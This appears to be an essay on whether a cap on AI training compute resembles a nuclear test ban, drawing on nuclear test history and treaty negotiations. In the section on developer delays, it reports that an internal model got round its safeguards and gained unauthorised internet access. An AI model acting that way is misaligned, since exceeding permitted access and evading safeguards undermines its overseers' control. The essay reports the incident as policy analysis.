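# Which stage of AI development corresponds to a nuclear test

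## The question, and the two development paths it compares

A nuclear test ban is an agreement by states to give up nuclear tests. A nuclear test is a nuclear explosion that a state sets off to learn about a weapon or its effects, not to attack anyone. A country that joins a ban may keep all its warheads and build more to designs it already trusts. A training cap is a proposed rule for artificial intelligence (AI) that would forbid developers to train a model with more than a stated amount of computation. People who favour training caps have looked to test bans for a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a test ban in support of its own cap.

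The test-ban precedent helps only if a training cap restricts AI development at the stage corresponding to the one where a test ban restricts weapons development. Anyone who calls a training cap "a test ban for AI" has to say which step in making an AI model corresponds to the nuclear explosion. Depending on the answer, a cap may let developers keep inventing and stop them only from proving a finished design (finding out whether it works and what it can do) and fielding it (putting it into service), or it may stop the inventing itself.

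That difference divides people who already agree that AI is moving too fast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants to slow the field without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A day after the second essay, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Whether a training cap fits Amodei's proposal or Lifland's depends on what it restricts.

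The literature on AI and nuclear weapons is large, but most of it doesn't address which stage of AI development corresponds to a nuclear test. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by governance problem, not by stage of development. Several of them study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. Hatz observes that those years are an implicit analogy for the present, when researchers expect much more powerful systems but do not yet have them. In this analogy, AI's equivalent of the test is a single event that has not yet happened. Constantini, in *Maybe It's Time for Silicon for Peace*, also finds no AI equivalent of Trinity, the 1945 test, and describes AI's progress as "a series of small explosions". A guest commentary from RUSI, a British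 defence institute, compares the danger of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to the worry of some Trinity scientists that the blast might ignite the atmosphere.

These comparisons are with a historic first. A test ban covers a more routine step, repeated for one weapon after another, so its AI counterpart has to be a step that each new model goes through.

### How a state makes a nuclear weapon

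The nuclear path begins with research, in which physicists learn that certain atomic nuclei split when struck by neutrons, and that the splitting can spread from atom to atom in a chain reaction. The state then needs fissile material, which can sustain such a reaction fast enough to explode. Natural uranium can't, so the state must either enrich it, which means concentrating its rare isotope uranium-235, or make plutonium in a reactor. Both methods require large industrial plants, and for most states seeking nuclear weapons, producing this material is the hard part.

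Some of the design work happens at the same time. Weapon designers work out how to bring the material together quickly enough that much of it reacts before it blows itself apart. They can test much of the design without a nuclear explosion, for instance by firing the conventional explosives around a dummy core or by running subcritical experiments, which use weapon materials but never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction.

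The designers then test a complete device by setting it off and measuring, among other things, its yield, which is the energy the explosion releases, expressed in kilotons or megatons of TNT. If the result satisfies them, the laboratory certifies the design, assuring its government that the weapon will perform as specified after years of storage and a journey by missile or aircraft. The test and certification together make up the proving of the weapon.

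In the production stage that follows, factories build copies, and each copy needs its own fissile material. Deployment puts the copies on missiles, bombers and submarines. The last step is use, meaning detonation against an enemy, and almost no weapon reaches it.

A test ban removes one step from the middle of this chain. It does not restrict the enrichment plant at one end or the submarine at the other. Its effect on the steps in between is less obvious, since a cautious government may hesitate to certify a design that it is not allowed to test.

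### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Engineers set these numbers through a training run, which is one continuous computation that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve by some measure. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips to run it can use the model.

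The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. One floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP here is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Developers complete runs of that size in reasonable time by using thousands of chips at once.

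Researchers start work on a new model by training small, inexpensive models to see which ideas about data, network structure and training method are worth scaling up. The first large run is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very broad body of data, much of it text. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a frontier run as a significant, expensive and lengthy undertaking that a company starts only after much planning and many internal checks.

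Post-training covers the later runs that prepare the pre-trained model for use. Developers might train it on examples of good answers, or give it tasks and reinforce whatever succeeds. Both count as training under the definitions that Scher and colleagues propose, because both change the model's weights. Writing a better instruction for a finished model doesn't count, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

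Next, the developer runs capability evaluations, which are structured trials of what the trained model can do, including dangerous things such as helping a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Internal deployment often comes before any customer sees the model. The developer uses the model for its own work, which now includes research on the next model. Release makes the model available to outsiders, either as a service that runs on the developer's machines or as weights that anyone can download.

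These stages don't always happen in order. Belfield notes that evaluators can test a model during the training run as well as after it, and that a regulator unhappy with the results could demand more post-training, which sends the model back a step. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it uses more computation to reason while it answers. The AI path also has no stage that corresponds closely to weapons production, because each new warhead needs more plutonium, while a model can be duplicated by copying a file. Running many copies at once does take many chips.

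Developers have recently begun to delay particular steps along this path. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic then put off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour fits what its makers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors, which restricts one kind of internal deployment but not training.

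The choice of stage may matter a lot. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay to pre-training, if other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. These figures come from a speculative model, and they aren't directly comparable because one is for a single delay and the other is for a standing rule. Still, they suggest that the effect of a pause depends heavily on what it interrupts, not just on how long it lasts.

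### Limits on quality and limits on quantity

Arms control has long used both qualitative limits, which restrict how advanced weapons may become, and quantitative limits, which restrict how many a party may hold. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a qualitative limit, a 150-kiloton ceiling on underground tests, which hindered the development of new, larger warheads but did not restrict the number of old ones. In 1991, they agreed to a quantitative limit of 6,000 deployed warheads each, regardless of how sophisticated the warheads were.

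Both ceilings contain a number, so the word "quantitative" can be confusing. Scher and colleagues write that "quantitative caps" are common in international agreements, meaning caps stated in figures, and they include the 150-kiloton limit. In arms-control terminology, that limit is qualitative.

The same distinction applies to AI. A training cap limits the size of any one run, and so roughly limits how capable a new model can become. It does not limit how many runs a developer makes under the cap or how many copies of a model it operates. A quantitative limit would cap the number of chips a company or country may own. Training runs and chip stocks can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts OpenAI's total stock of computing hardware at over $15 billion, growing about 2.2-fold a year, and argues that training runs could keep growing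 fivefold a year even if growth in the stock slowed. A developer can do this for a while by giving a larger share of its chips to one run.

Some rules are neither, such as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues that would forbid chip clusters more powerful than sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. It governs where chips may be and who monitors them, but doesn't limit how many a country may have.

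### What might count as the test

Training caps rest on the assumption that the large training run corresponds to a nuclear test. The run is a distinct event of measurable size, and nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before the run has produced it. Daley calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can give outsiders evidence before the model is complete and in use. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also identified training on industrial-scale chips as the AI activity to verify, though an activity can be worth verifying without corresponding to a test.

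If the training run is the test, a training cap resembles a ban on tests above a certain size. On its own, it would leave research, small experiments and existing models in place, much as a test ban leaves laboratories and arsenals in place. Even supporters of the proposal don't claim a perfect fit. In a talk on the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that such things had been done before "to some extent".

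Capability evaluation is a candidate because it serves a similar purpose to a weapon test. Designers test a finished device to learn whether it works and how powerful it is, and developers evaluate a finished model to learn the same sort of thing. On this reading, training corresponds to the earlier work of designing and building the weapon. A training cap would then intervene earlier than a test ban, because it would prevent the model from existing, while a test ban only prevents a device from being tested. The literal counterpart of a test ban would be a rule that let developers train any model but forbade them to evaluate it.

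First deployment is a candidate because it is the first time a model does real work under conditions its developer does not fully control. On this reading too, a training cap would limit development itself, and the closer equivalent of a test ban would be a ban on putting a trained model to work. Amodei, for example, proposes a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help to improve its successors, and would let the government block commercial releases. Treating deployment as the test also requires specifying which deployment, since a model may be used inside the company for some time before its public release. The deployment and evaluation readings are both inferences from comparing the two paths, whereas published comparisons mainly concern training and chips.

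Some of those comparisons point to a fourth possibility, that training corresponds to making the weapon, or the material for it, rather than testing it. Belfield likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both depend on a scarce input that is hard to produce, and both occupy a large site that outsiders can detect and monitor. On this view, the closest precedents for a training cap would be the rules on enrichment and fissile material, which aim to keep states from acquiring what they need to build a bomb, and test bans would have little relevance.

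In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare uranium enrichment with the manufacture of advanced AI chips, one step before their use in training. They want governments to treat these chips as they treat enriched uranium. In this comparison, the amount of computation helps determine a model's capabilities, as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. But if the chips are the uranium, the training run could correspond to either assembling the bomb or detonating it.

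## The historical record: what nuclear tests were for

Eight countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017, more than half of them by the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025). CTBT stands for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Governments tested to check new designs, gather data for later ones, measure the effects of an explosion, make sure that a warhead would not go off by accident, check ageing weapons and show other countries what they had. A stage of AI development might serve only some of these purposes, so the comparison depends on which of them required an explosion.

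### The bomb that needed a test and the bomb that didn't

During the Second World War, the Los Alamos laboratory planned to build two gun-type atomic bombs, one with uranium and one with plutonium. In a gun-type bomb, an explosive charge fires one piece of fissile material into another, and the two together are large enough to sustain a chain reaction. Experiments in the spring of 1944 cast doubt on the plutonium version (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Plutonium made in a reactor contains plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. These neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little yield. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun that July and turned to implosion, in which surrounding high explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction.

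The air force dropped the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without a full-scale test. Los Alamos had tested every component separately, and experiments with the uranium had confirmed the masses that the design needed. Carr, a historian at the laboratory, calls the odds of a malfunction "astronomically small". But the design used enriched uranium so inefficiently that the United States could not have built more of these bombs quickly, which is why the laboratory kept working on implosion.

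Nobody had the same confidence in the implosion bomb. It depended on dozens of detonators firing together and on precisely shaped blocks of explosive. Some blocks had air bubbles, which a senior chemist drilled out and filled by hand. Two days before the test, the laboratory imploded a full-scale copy without plutonium, and the first results were discouraging. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, gave two reasons for holding it. The first was the enormous gap between the experiments and theory and a working bomb. The second was that if the first bomb failed over Japan, the Americans would lose surprise and might give the enemy recoverable plutonium.

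The Trinity test, on 16 July 1945, showed that the design worked. Establishing the yield took longer, because scientists have to infer it from the evidence a test produces. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) gives the accepted yield as about 21 kilotons, but an early radiochemical measurement put it at 18.4, and a later analysis of the glassy material the explosion left in the desert put it at 13.

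South Africa later built six gun-type uranium bombs without a known nuclear test. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) dates the first to 1979, eight years after the programme began. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done so.

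Pakistan didn't test until 1998, but it may have relied on an earlier Chinese test. MacKenzie reports that US officials said China gave Pakistan the detailed design of an implosion warhead, reportedly one that China had successfully exploded in 1966. Even with the design, Pakistan apparently took several years to master implosion. A government can therefore get a usable weapon without testing, but it has to accept a bulky and wasteful design or copy one that another country has tested.

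### Why better designs needed more tests

Most nuclear powers wanted smaller, lighter and more powerful weapons than these. An important step was boosting, in which a small amount of gas inside a fission bomb undergoes fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, as the bomb begins to explode. The fusion releases neutrons that make the fission much more efficient. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, has a fission stage, the primary, whose energy ignites a separate fusion stage, the secondary. If boosting falls short, the primary may fail to ignite the secondary, and the weapon may yield a small fraction of what its designers intended.

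Boosting is hard to study in a laboratory because the fusion starts only once the fission explosion is under way. Designers therefore depended on computer programs, which they called codes, and on tests to correct them. MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers, who told them that codes left out major pieces of physics and accounted for 95% of the phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25% of it. They would not use a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. Between 10% and 30% of American tests served only to improve the designers' understanding of the physics, rather than to try out a weapon design.

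The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designers also learned things from testing that they couldn't put into code. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people have not written down, and perhaps could not. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and gave up. New recruits needed about five years to become useful, and by one estimate the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if they all retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and a country that wanted them back would have to redo much of the original work.

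The record gives this argument considerable support, but some of the evidence weighs against it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the Trinity device from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to make a near copy. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one of them left its tower standing. But the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked. Three of the four countries that built a hydrogen bomb after the United States also moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had, and the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more confident of their calculations for the secondary than for the primary. So designers probably depended on tests most for compact, boosted primaries, where a small error could spoil the whole weapon.

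Many of the designers opposed a test ban, which gave them a motive to stress how much they needed tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but add that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

Nuclear laboratories most wanted to know whether a particular warhead would go off over its target after years in storage, but they never tested that. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist of technology, argued in a 1993 article on testing in general that engineers project from a test to real use by judging the two similar enough, and that anyone who rejects that judgement can reject the conclusion without disputing the test result. Nuclear designers had to make such judgements constantly, because factory-made warheads differed from laboratory prototypes and no two batches of the same material were quite alike.

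### Castle Bravo: a test that did harm

On 1 March 1954, the United States set off a thermonuclear device called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the first test of the Castle series. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* calls it the first deliverable thermonuclear device. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a detailed US government history, insist that it was an experiment to get data for designing practical high-yield weapons, not a weapon itself. The test produced that data at once, and its success made another design in the series obsolete, so the scientists cancelled that design's test even though the device was already assembled on site.

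Bravo's designers expected about 5 or 6 megatons and got 15, the largest yield of any American test. The usual explanation is that they overlooked reactions in the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, when neutrons strike it. The rest was lithium-7. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the Los Alamos model of the yield left out the reactions of lithium-7. But fast neutrons in the explosion broke lithium-7 into tritium and helium, according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People*. The lithium-7 therefore added fuel that the model had not counted. For the same reason, Romeo, a later test in the series, yielded 11 megatons, about three times its prediction. The exact cause of the error was still classified in 2014,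 according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The authorities evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 US military personnel, and Rongelap became uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. The fallout also reached 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The Archive cites a later National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout from US testing might account for as much as 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. Public anger over Bravo helped start the movement for a test moratorium, which eventually led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

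Kunkle and Ristvet make a good case that the unexpected yield from the missing lithium reaction worsened Bravo's fallout but was not its only cause. Even at the predicted yield, they argue, the cloud would have been large enough to drop fallout on Rongelap. The test site also made Bravo more dangerous. The scientists put the device on a reef because their instruments needed solid ground, and the blast lifted pulverised coral that fell back quickly as fallout. They fired most of the other Castle devices from barges, partly to avoid this.

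Two weeks before the test, the designers had sent its leaders an upper limit of about 15 megatons, a yield they didn't expect but thought safety planning should allow for. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had based the distances for aircraft on an even higher figure instead of the best estimate. This made the people closest to the test safer, and Kunkle and Ristvet think it may have prevented immediate deaths.

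### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

Physicists had faced a much larger worst case before Trinity. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion of the nitrogen in the air and end all life. No test could answer that question safely, because a bad result would have been the catastrophe itself, so the physicists had to calculate the answer first. They concluded that it could not happen. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they already knew this when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it at the time of the test.

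The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity. It may not follow the earlier calculation exactly. As with a fire, burning spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain would come from nitrogen nuclei fusing, and the main loss from hot electrons radiating energy away through the transparent air. The three physicists compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. Wherever they didn't know a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition most likely. For example, they assumed that every close collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction.

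Even on these assumptions, the losses were always greater than the gains, though at the highest temperatures they were only about 1.6 times as large. But a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to such temperatures, far more than any bomb under consideration could, and a further effect would then drain still more energy from the electrons. The physicists still left open a remote chance that some less simple form of burning could sustain itself, and concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

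LA-602's calculation was sounder than Bravo's yield forecast because it aimed to find a limit, not a best guess. Using pessimistic values protects against errors in the quantities a calculation includes, but less against a process it leaves out, which was the error in Bravo's forecast. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI developers make a comparable calculation of the chance of losing control of a very advanced system.

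### Effects, accidents, old weapons and displays of power

Trinity tested a design, but it also served to measure the effects of an explosion. The scientists put the device on a 100-foot tower partly so that their blast measurements would apply to a bomb bursting in the air over a target. As a rehearsal, they had blown up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with radioactive liquid, to calibrate their instruments and study how fallout might spread. Other tests had little to do with whether a design worked. By the Crossroads tests at Bikini in 1946, the United States already knew that the Nagasaki type of bomb worked, and it used bombs of that type against a fleet of empty warships to learn what they did to ships.

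Safety tests had almost the opposite aim to other tests. They checked that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if a crash, a fire or a bullet set off its conventional explosive at one point. In Project 56, a series held in Nevada in the winter of 1955–56, American scientists set off the explosive at one point in each of four devices. They wanted no nuclear yield, or almost none, so these experiments are borderline cases of nuclear tests.

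Warheads change in storage as their materials decay and corrode, and replacement parts are never quite identical to the originals. A laboratory could explode a warhead from the stockpile to see whether it still worked, but the laboratories relied mostly on inspection and designers' judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi give an example from the manufacture of the W84, a cruise-missile warhead. No method could check the quality of certain metal bonds without destroying them, and the best way to tell whether a surface was clean enough to bond was for a worker to look at it.

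Countries also tested nuclear weapons to show others what they could do. India's first test, in 1974, demonstrated that it could make a nuclear explosive, although the government called the explosion peaceful and denied that the device was a bomb. North Korea's test in 2017 was about 16 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Lozano (2025) argues in *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones* that such displays have a drawback, because North Korea alarmed its adversaries but also made its capabilities more predictable and helped them plan countermeasures. Sometimes a test mainly informs the government that owns the weapon. The timing of Trinity depended partly on the Potsdam Conference, because President Truman needed to know whether he had an atomic bomb before he negotiated with Stalin.

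### What replaced testing after 1992

The United States held its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992, and Congress imposed a moratorium soon afterwards. The government set up a programme called stockpile stewardship to keep the country's thousands of warheads reliable without nuclear explosions. Engineers inspect the warheads and replace worn parts, and scientists carry out subcritical experiments to see how plutonium behaves under the shock of high explosives. The zero-yield standard of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty permits these experiments because they involve no self-sustaining chain reaction.

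Simulation took over much of the rest. The laboratories run their codes on some of the world's most powerful computers and check the results against data from decades of tests. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* describes a generation of designers who have seen nuclear explosions only on screens and in virtual-reality chambers. The concern about tacit knowledge applies to them because they can't learn from testing what their predecessors learned.

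So far, stewardship seems to have worked for existing US weapons. The directors of the US weapons laboratories have judged that they don't need explosive tests to keep the arsenal reliable, and the Arms Control Association says the programme has done better than people expected. The association has long supported the test ban, but the laboratories have no obvious reason to share its bias. However, the association also quotes a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that even experienced nuclear powers would probably need several more multi-kiloton tests before they could deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of their past tests. Simulation can replace explosions for designs close to those the laboratories have already tested, but it becomes less trustworthy as designs differ more from them.

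The meaning of "test" has become less clear since then. In October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume. A few days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested that Trump meant tests without a nuclear explosion, a kind of experiment the United States had been doing all along.

### Six questions for any stage of AI development

The nuclear record suggests six questions for deciding how closely a stage of AI development corresponds to a nuclear test.

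1. **Does it show whether the design works?** Trinity did. An AI stage does so only if developers can't be reasonably confident of the answer beforehand, as Los Alamos was with the uranium gun.
2. **Does it supply data for the next design?** If it does, a ban would slow future development as well as keeping the present system out of service.
3. **Can it do harm itself?** Bravo injured people although nobody used it as a weapon. For AI, what matters is whether a model could cause damage during the stage, not only whether it might do so later.
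4. **Does it show others what the owner has?** Governments sometimes tested for this reason. An AI developer could go through a stage in secret, or could publish the results to impress investors, customers or rivals.
5. **Can outsiders detect it?** Bravo became public when the Japanese fishing boat came home. A stage that leaves no trace outside the company would be much harder to ban, however well it matched a test in other ways.
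6. **Can a usable weapon be had without it?** South Africa managed without a nuclear test, but no country can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. If a developer can't get a usable model without going through a stage, then in this respect that stage is closer to making the material or building the bomb than to testing it.

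## Treaty texts: what test bans forbade and what they left free

Four treaties have restricted nuclear tests. The first, in 1963, banned them everywhere except underground. Two more in the 1970s capped the yield of underground explosions, and the fourth, in 1996, banned nuclear explosions altogether. None of them limits the production of fissile material, the number of warheads or their deployment.

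Governments first considered a broader bargain than a test ban. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, a history with the text of the 1963 treaty, traces the negotiations back to a Soviet plan of May 1955, which combined a test ban with cuts in conventional forces and the elimination of nuclear weapons. The Western powers then would agree to end testing only if there was progress in other areas, particularly a halt to producing fissile material for weapons. The United States and Britain dropped that condition in January 1959, but France kept it and tested its first bomb the following year. The test ban became a separate measure only after the broader bargain had stalled, so its narrow scope doesn't show that negotiators thought testing was the most important stage to control.

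### The 1963 treaty and the inspection dispute

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to carry out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The ban covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, because a country could learn about weapons from those too. Underground tests of any yield stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border.

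The preamble to the 1963 treaty gives general disarmament as the principal aim, along with ending all nuclear tests and radioactive contamination. Contamination had worried the public most. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* describes growing alarm about the build-up of fallout and possible genetic damage as people learned that fallout reached every region. By moving the explosions underground, the treaty dealt with most of the contamination without stopping weapons development.

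According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the official record of 1961 to 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the negotiator Averell Harriman assured the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Limited Test Ban Treaty would not prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war. In August 1963, before the Senate had approved the treaty, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests.

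Negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. An underground explosion can resemble a small earthquake, and seismologists at the time could not always tell the two apart. Experts from both blocs had met in Geneva in 1958 and proposed 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, with on-site inspections of ambiguous events. New data from American underground tests then showed that the experts' methods worked less well than they had believed.

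The United States wanted enough inspections to deter cheating, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than about three a year as spying. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), a letter from the chief American negotiator, explains how Washington arrived at its figures. It had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean at most 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more events, which could raise the number of inspections to 20.

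Better instruments allowed Arthur Dean to lower the American demand to eight or ten inspections. His Soviet counterpart would accept no more than two or three. Dean objected that this would in practice mean only one, because the inspecting side would always want to keep some in reserve. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting what he took to be Dean's offer of two to four inspections, but Dean denied having made such an offer. The United States eventually came down to seven, but the Soviet Union still refused.

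Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert. Dean's letter partly supports this. The number of unidentified events was a scientific question, but seismology could not show that inspecting one in five was enough. The two sides also disagreed about the area each inspection could cover, who would serve on the teams and which events would qualify, and a compromise at five inspections would not have resolved those disagreements.

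In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to the three environments where both sides thought they could police a ban with their existing equipment, and finished the treaty in ten days.

### The 150-kiloton limits of 1974 and 1976

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) banned US and Soviet underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Each country also promised to keep its tests "to a minimum", but the treaty set no number. It allowed smaller underground tests and did not restrict any other step in making a weapon. Its declared aims were an early end to the nuclear arms race and, eventually, an end to all testing.

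The limit came from a political negotiation, which van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe in *The Politics of Verification*. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow, but before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored compliance with any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the United States most likely chose 150 because it would interfere least with its weapons programme. The United States had already stopped high-yield tests in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas.

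The 1974 treaty exempted peaceful explosions, so the two countries needed a second agreement to cover them. The U.S. State Department's history of the 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty explains that a nuclear device for digging a canal uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. The 1976 treaty therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to any single peaceful explosion. A group of explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150, the other side had to be able to measure each explosion separately. Peaceful explosions within these limits stayed legal, even in another country that had asked for them. The limits were meant to stop either side from using peaceful explosions to gain the weapons knowledge that the 1974 treaty denied it.

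The negotiators distinguished weapon tests from peaceful explosions by location, so inspectors didn't have to work out what the other government intended. They classed every nuclear explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapon test and every explosion elsewhere as peaceful. An agreed statement confined development tests of any nuclear explosive to the weapons sites.

### Working out a yield from the shaking

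A limit in kilotons requires a way to measure kilotons from outside the country. In the 1970s and 1980s each side relied mainly on seismic waves. Analysts calculated an explosion's magnitude, which rises by one for every tenfold increase in the size of the waves, and inferred the yield from a formula:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and they depend on the rock. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a as 4.45 and b as 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. For well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada, the values are 3.92 and 0.81.

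The logarithm of 150 is about 2.176, so an explosion exactly at the treaty limit would register as follows:

- **Semipalatinsk:** 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 ≈ 6.08
- **Nevada:** 3.92 + 0.81 × 2.176 ≈ 5.68

Suppose an American analyst recorded the Soviet explosion at magnitude 6.08 and used the Nevada formula. Solving 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y would give a yield of about 467 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit. By the same formulas, a Soviet test of only about 44 kilotons would produce the magnitude that the United States associated with 150 kilotons.

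The difference arises because the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. American scientists had known since the mid-1960s that they needed a correction. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965. The constants the US government used were classified, so the worked example shows the size of the problem but does not reproduce an official estimate.

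Yet disputes over the correction continued for years, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that failure to account properly for geology had led to overestimated yields and false claims of cheating. Van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit after the best available correction, but all were within the expected random scatter. Both men worked for organisations with a stake in the debate, a seismology consortium and an environmental group, but their finding agrees with Evernden and Marsh's.

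As a remedy, the 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data on tests of known yield at each site, but only after ratification. The United States delayed ratification, partly because senators doubted that the country could measure Soviet yields, and the exchange did not take place until 1988. The two countries also held joint experiments in which, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, experts assessed each other's measurement methods. Under the final protocol, if one side planned a test with a yield above 50 kilotons, the other could place sensors in a nearby hole and measure the shock wave directly. Both treaties entered into force in December 1990.

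### The comprehensive ban of 1996

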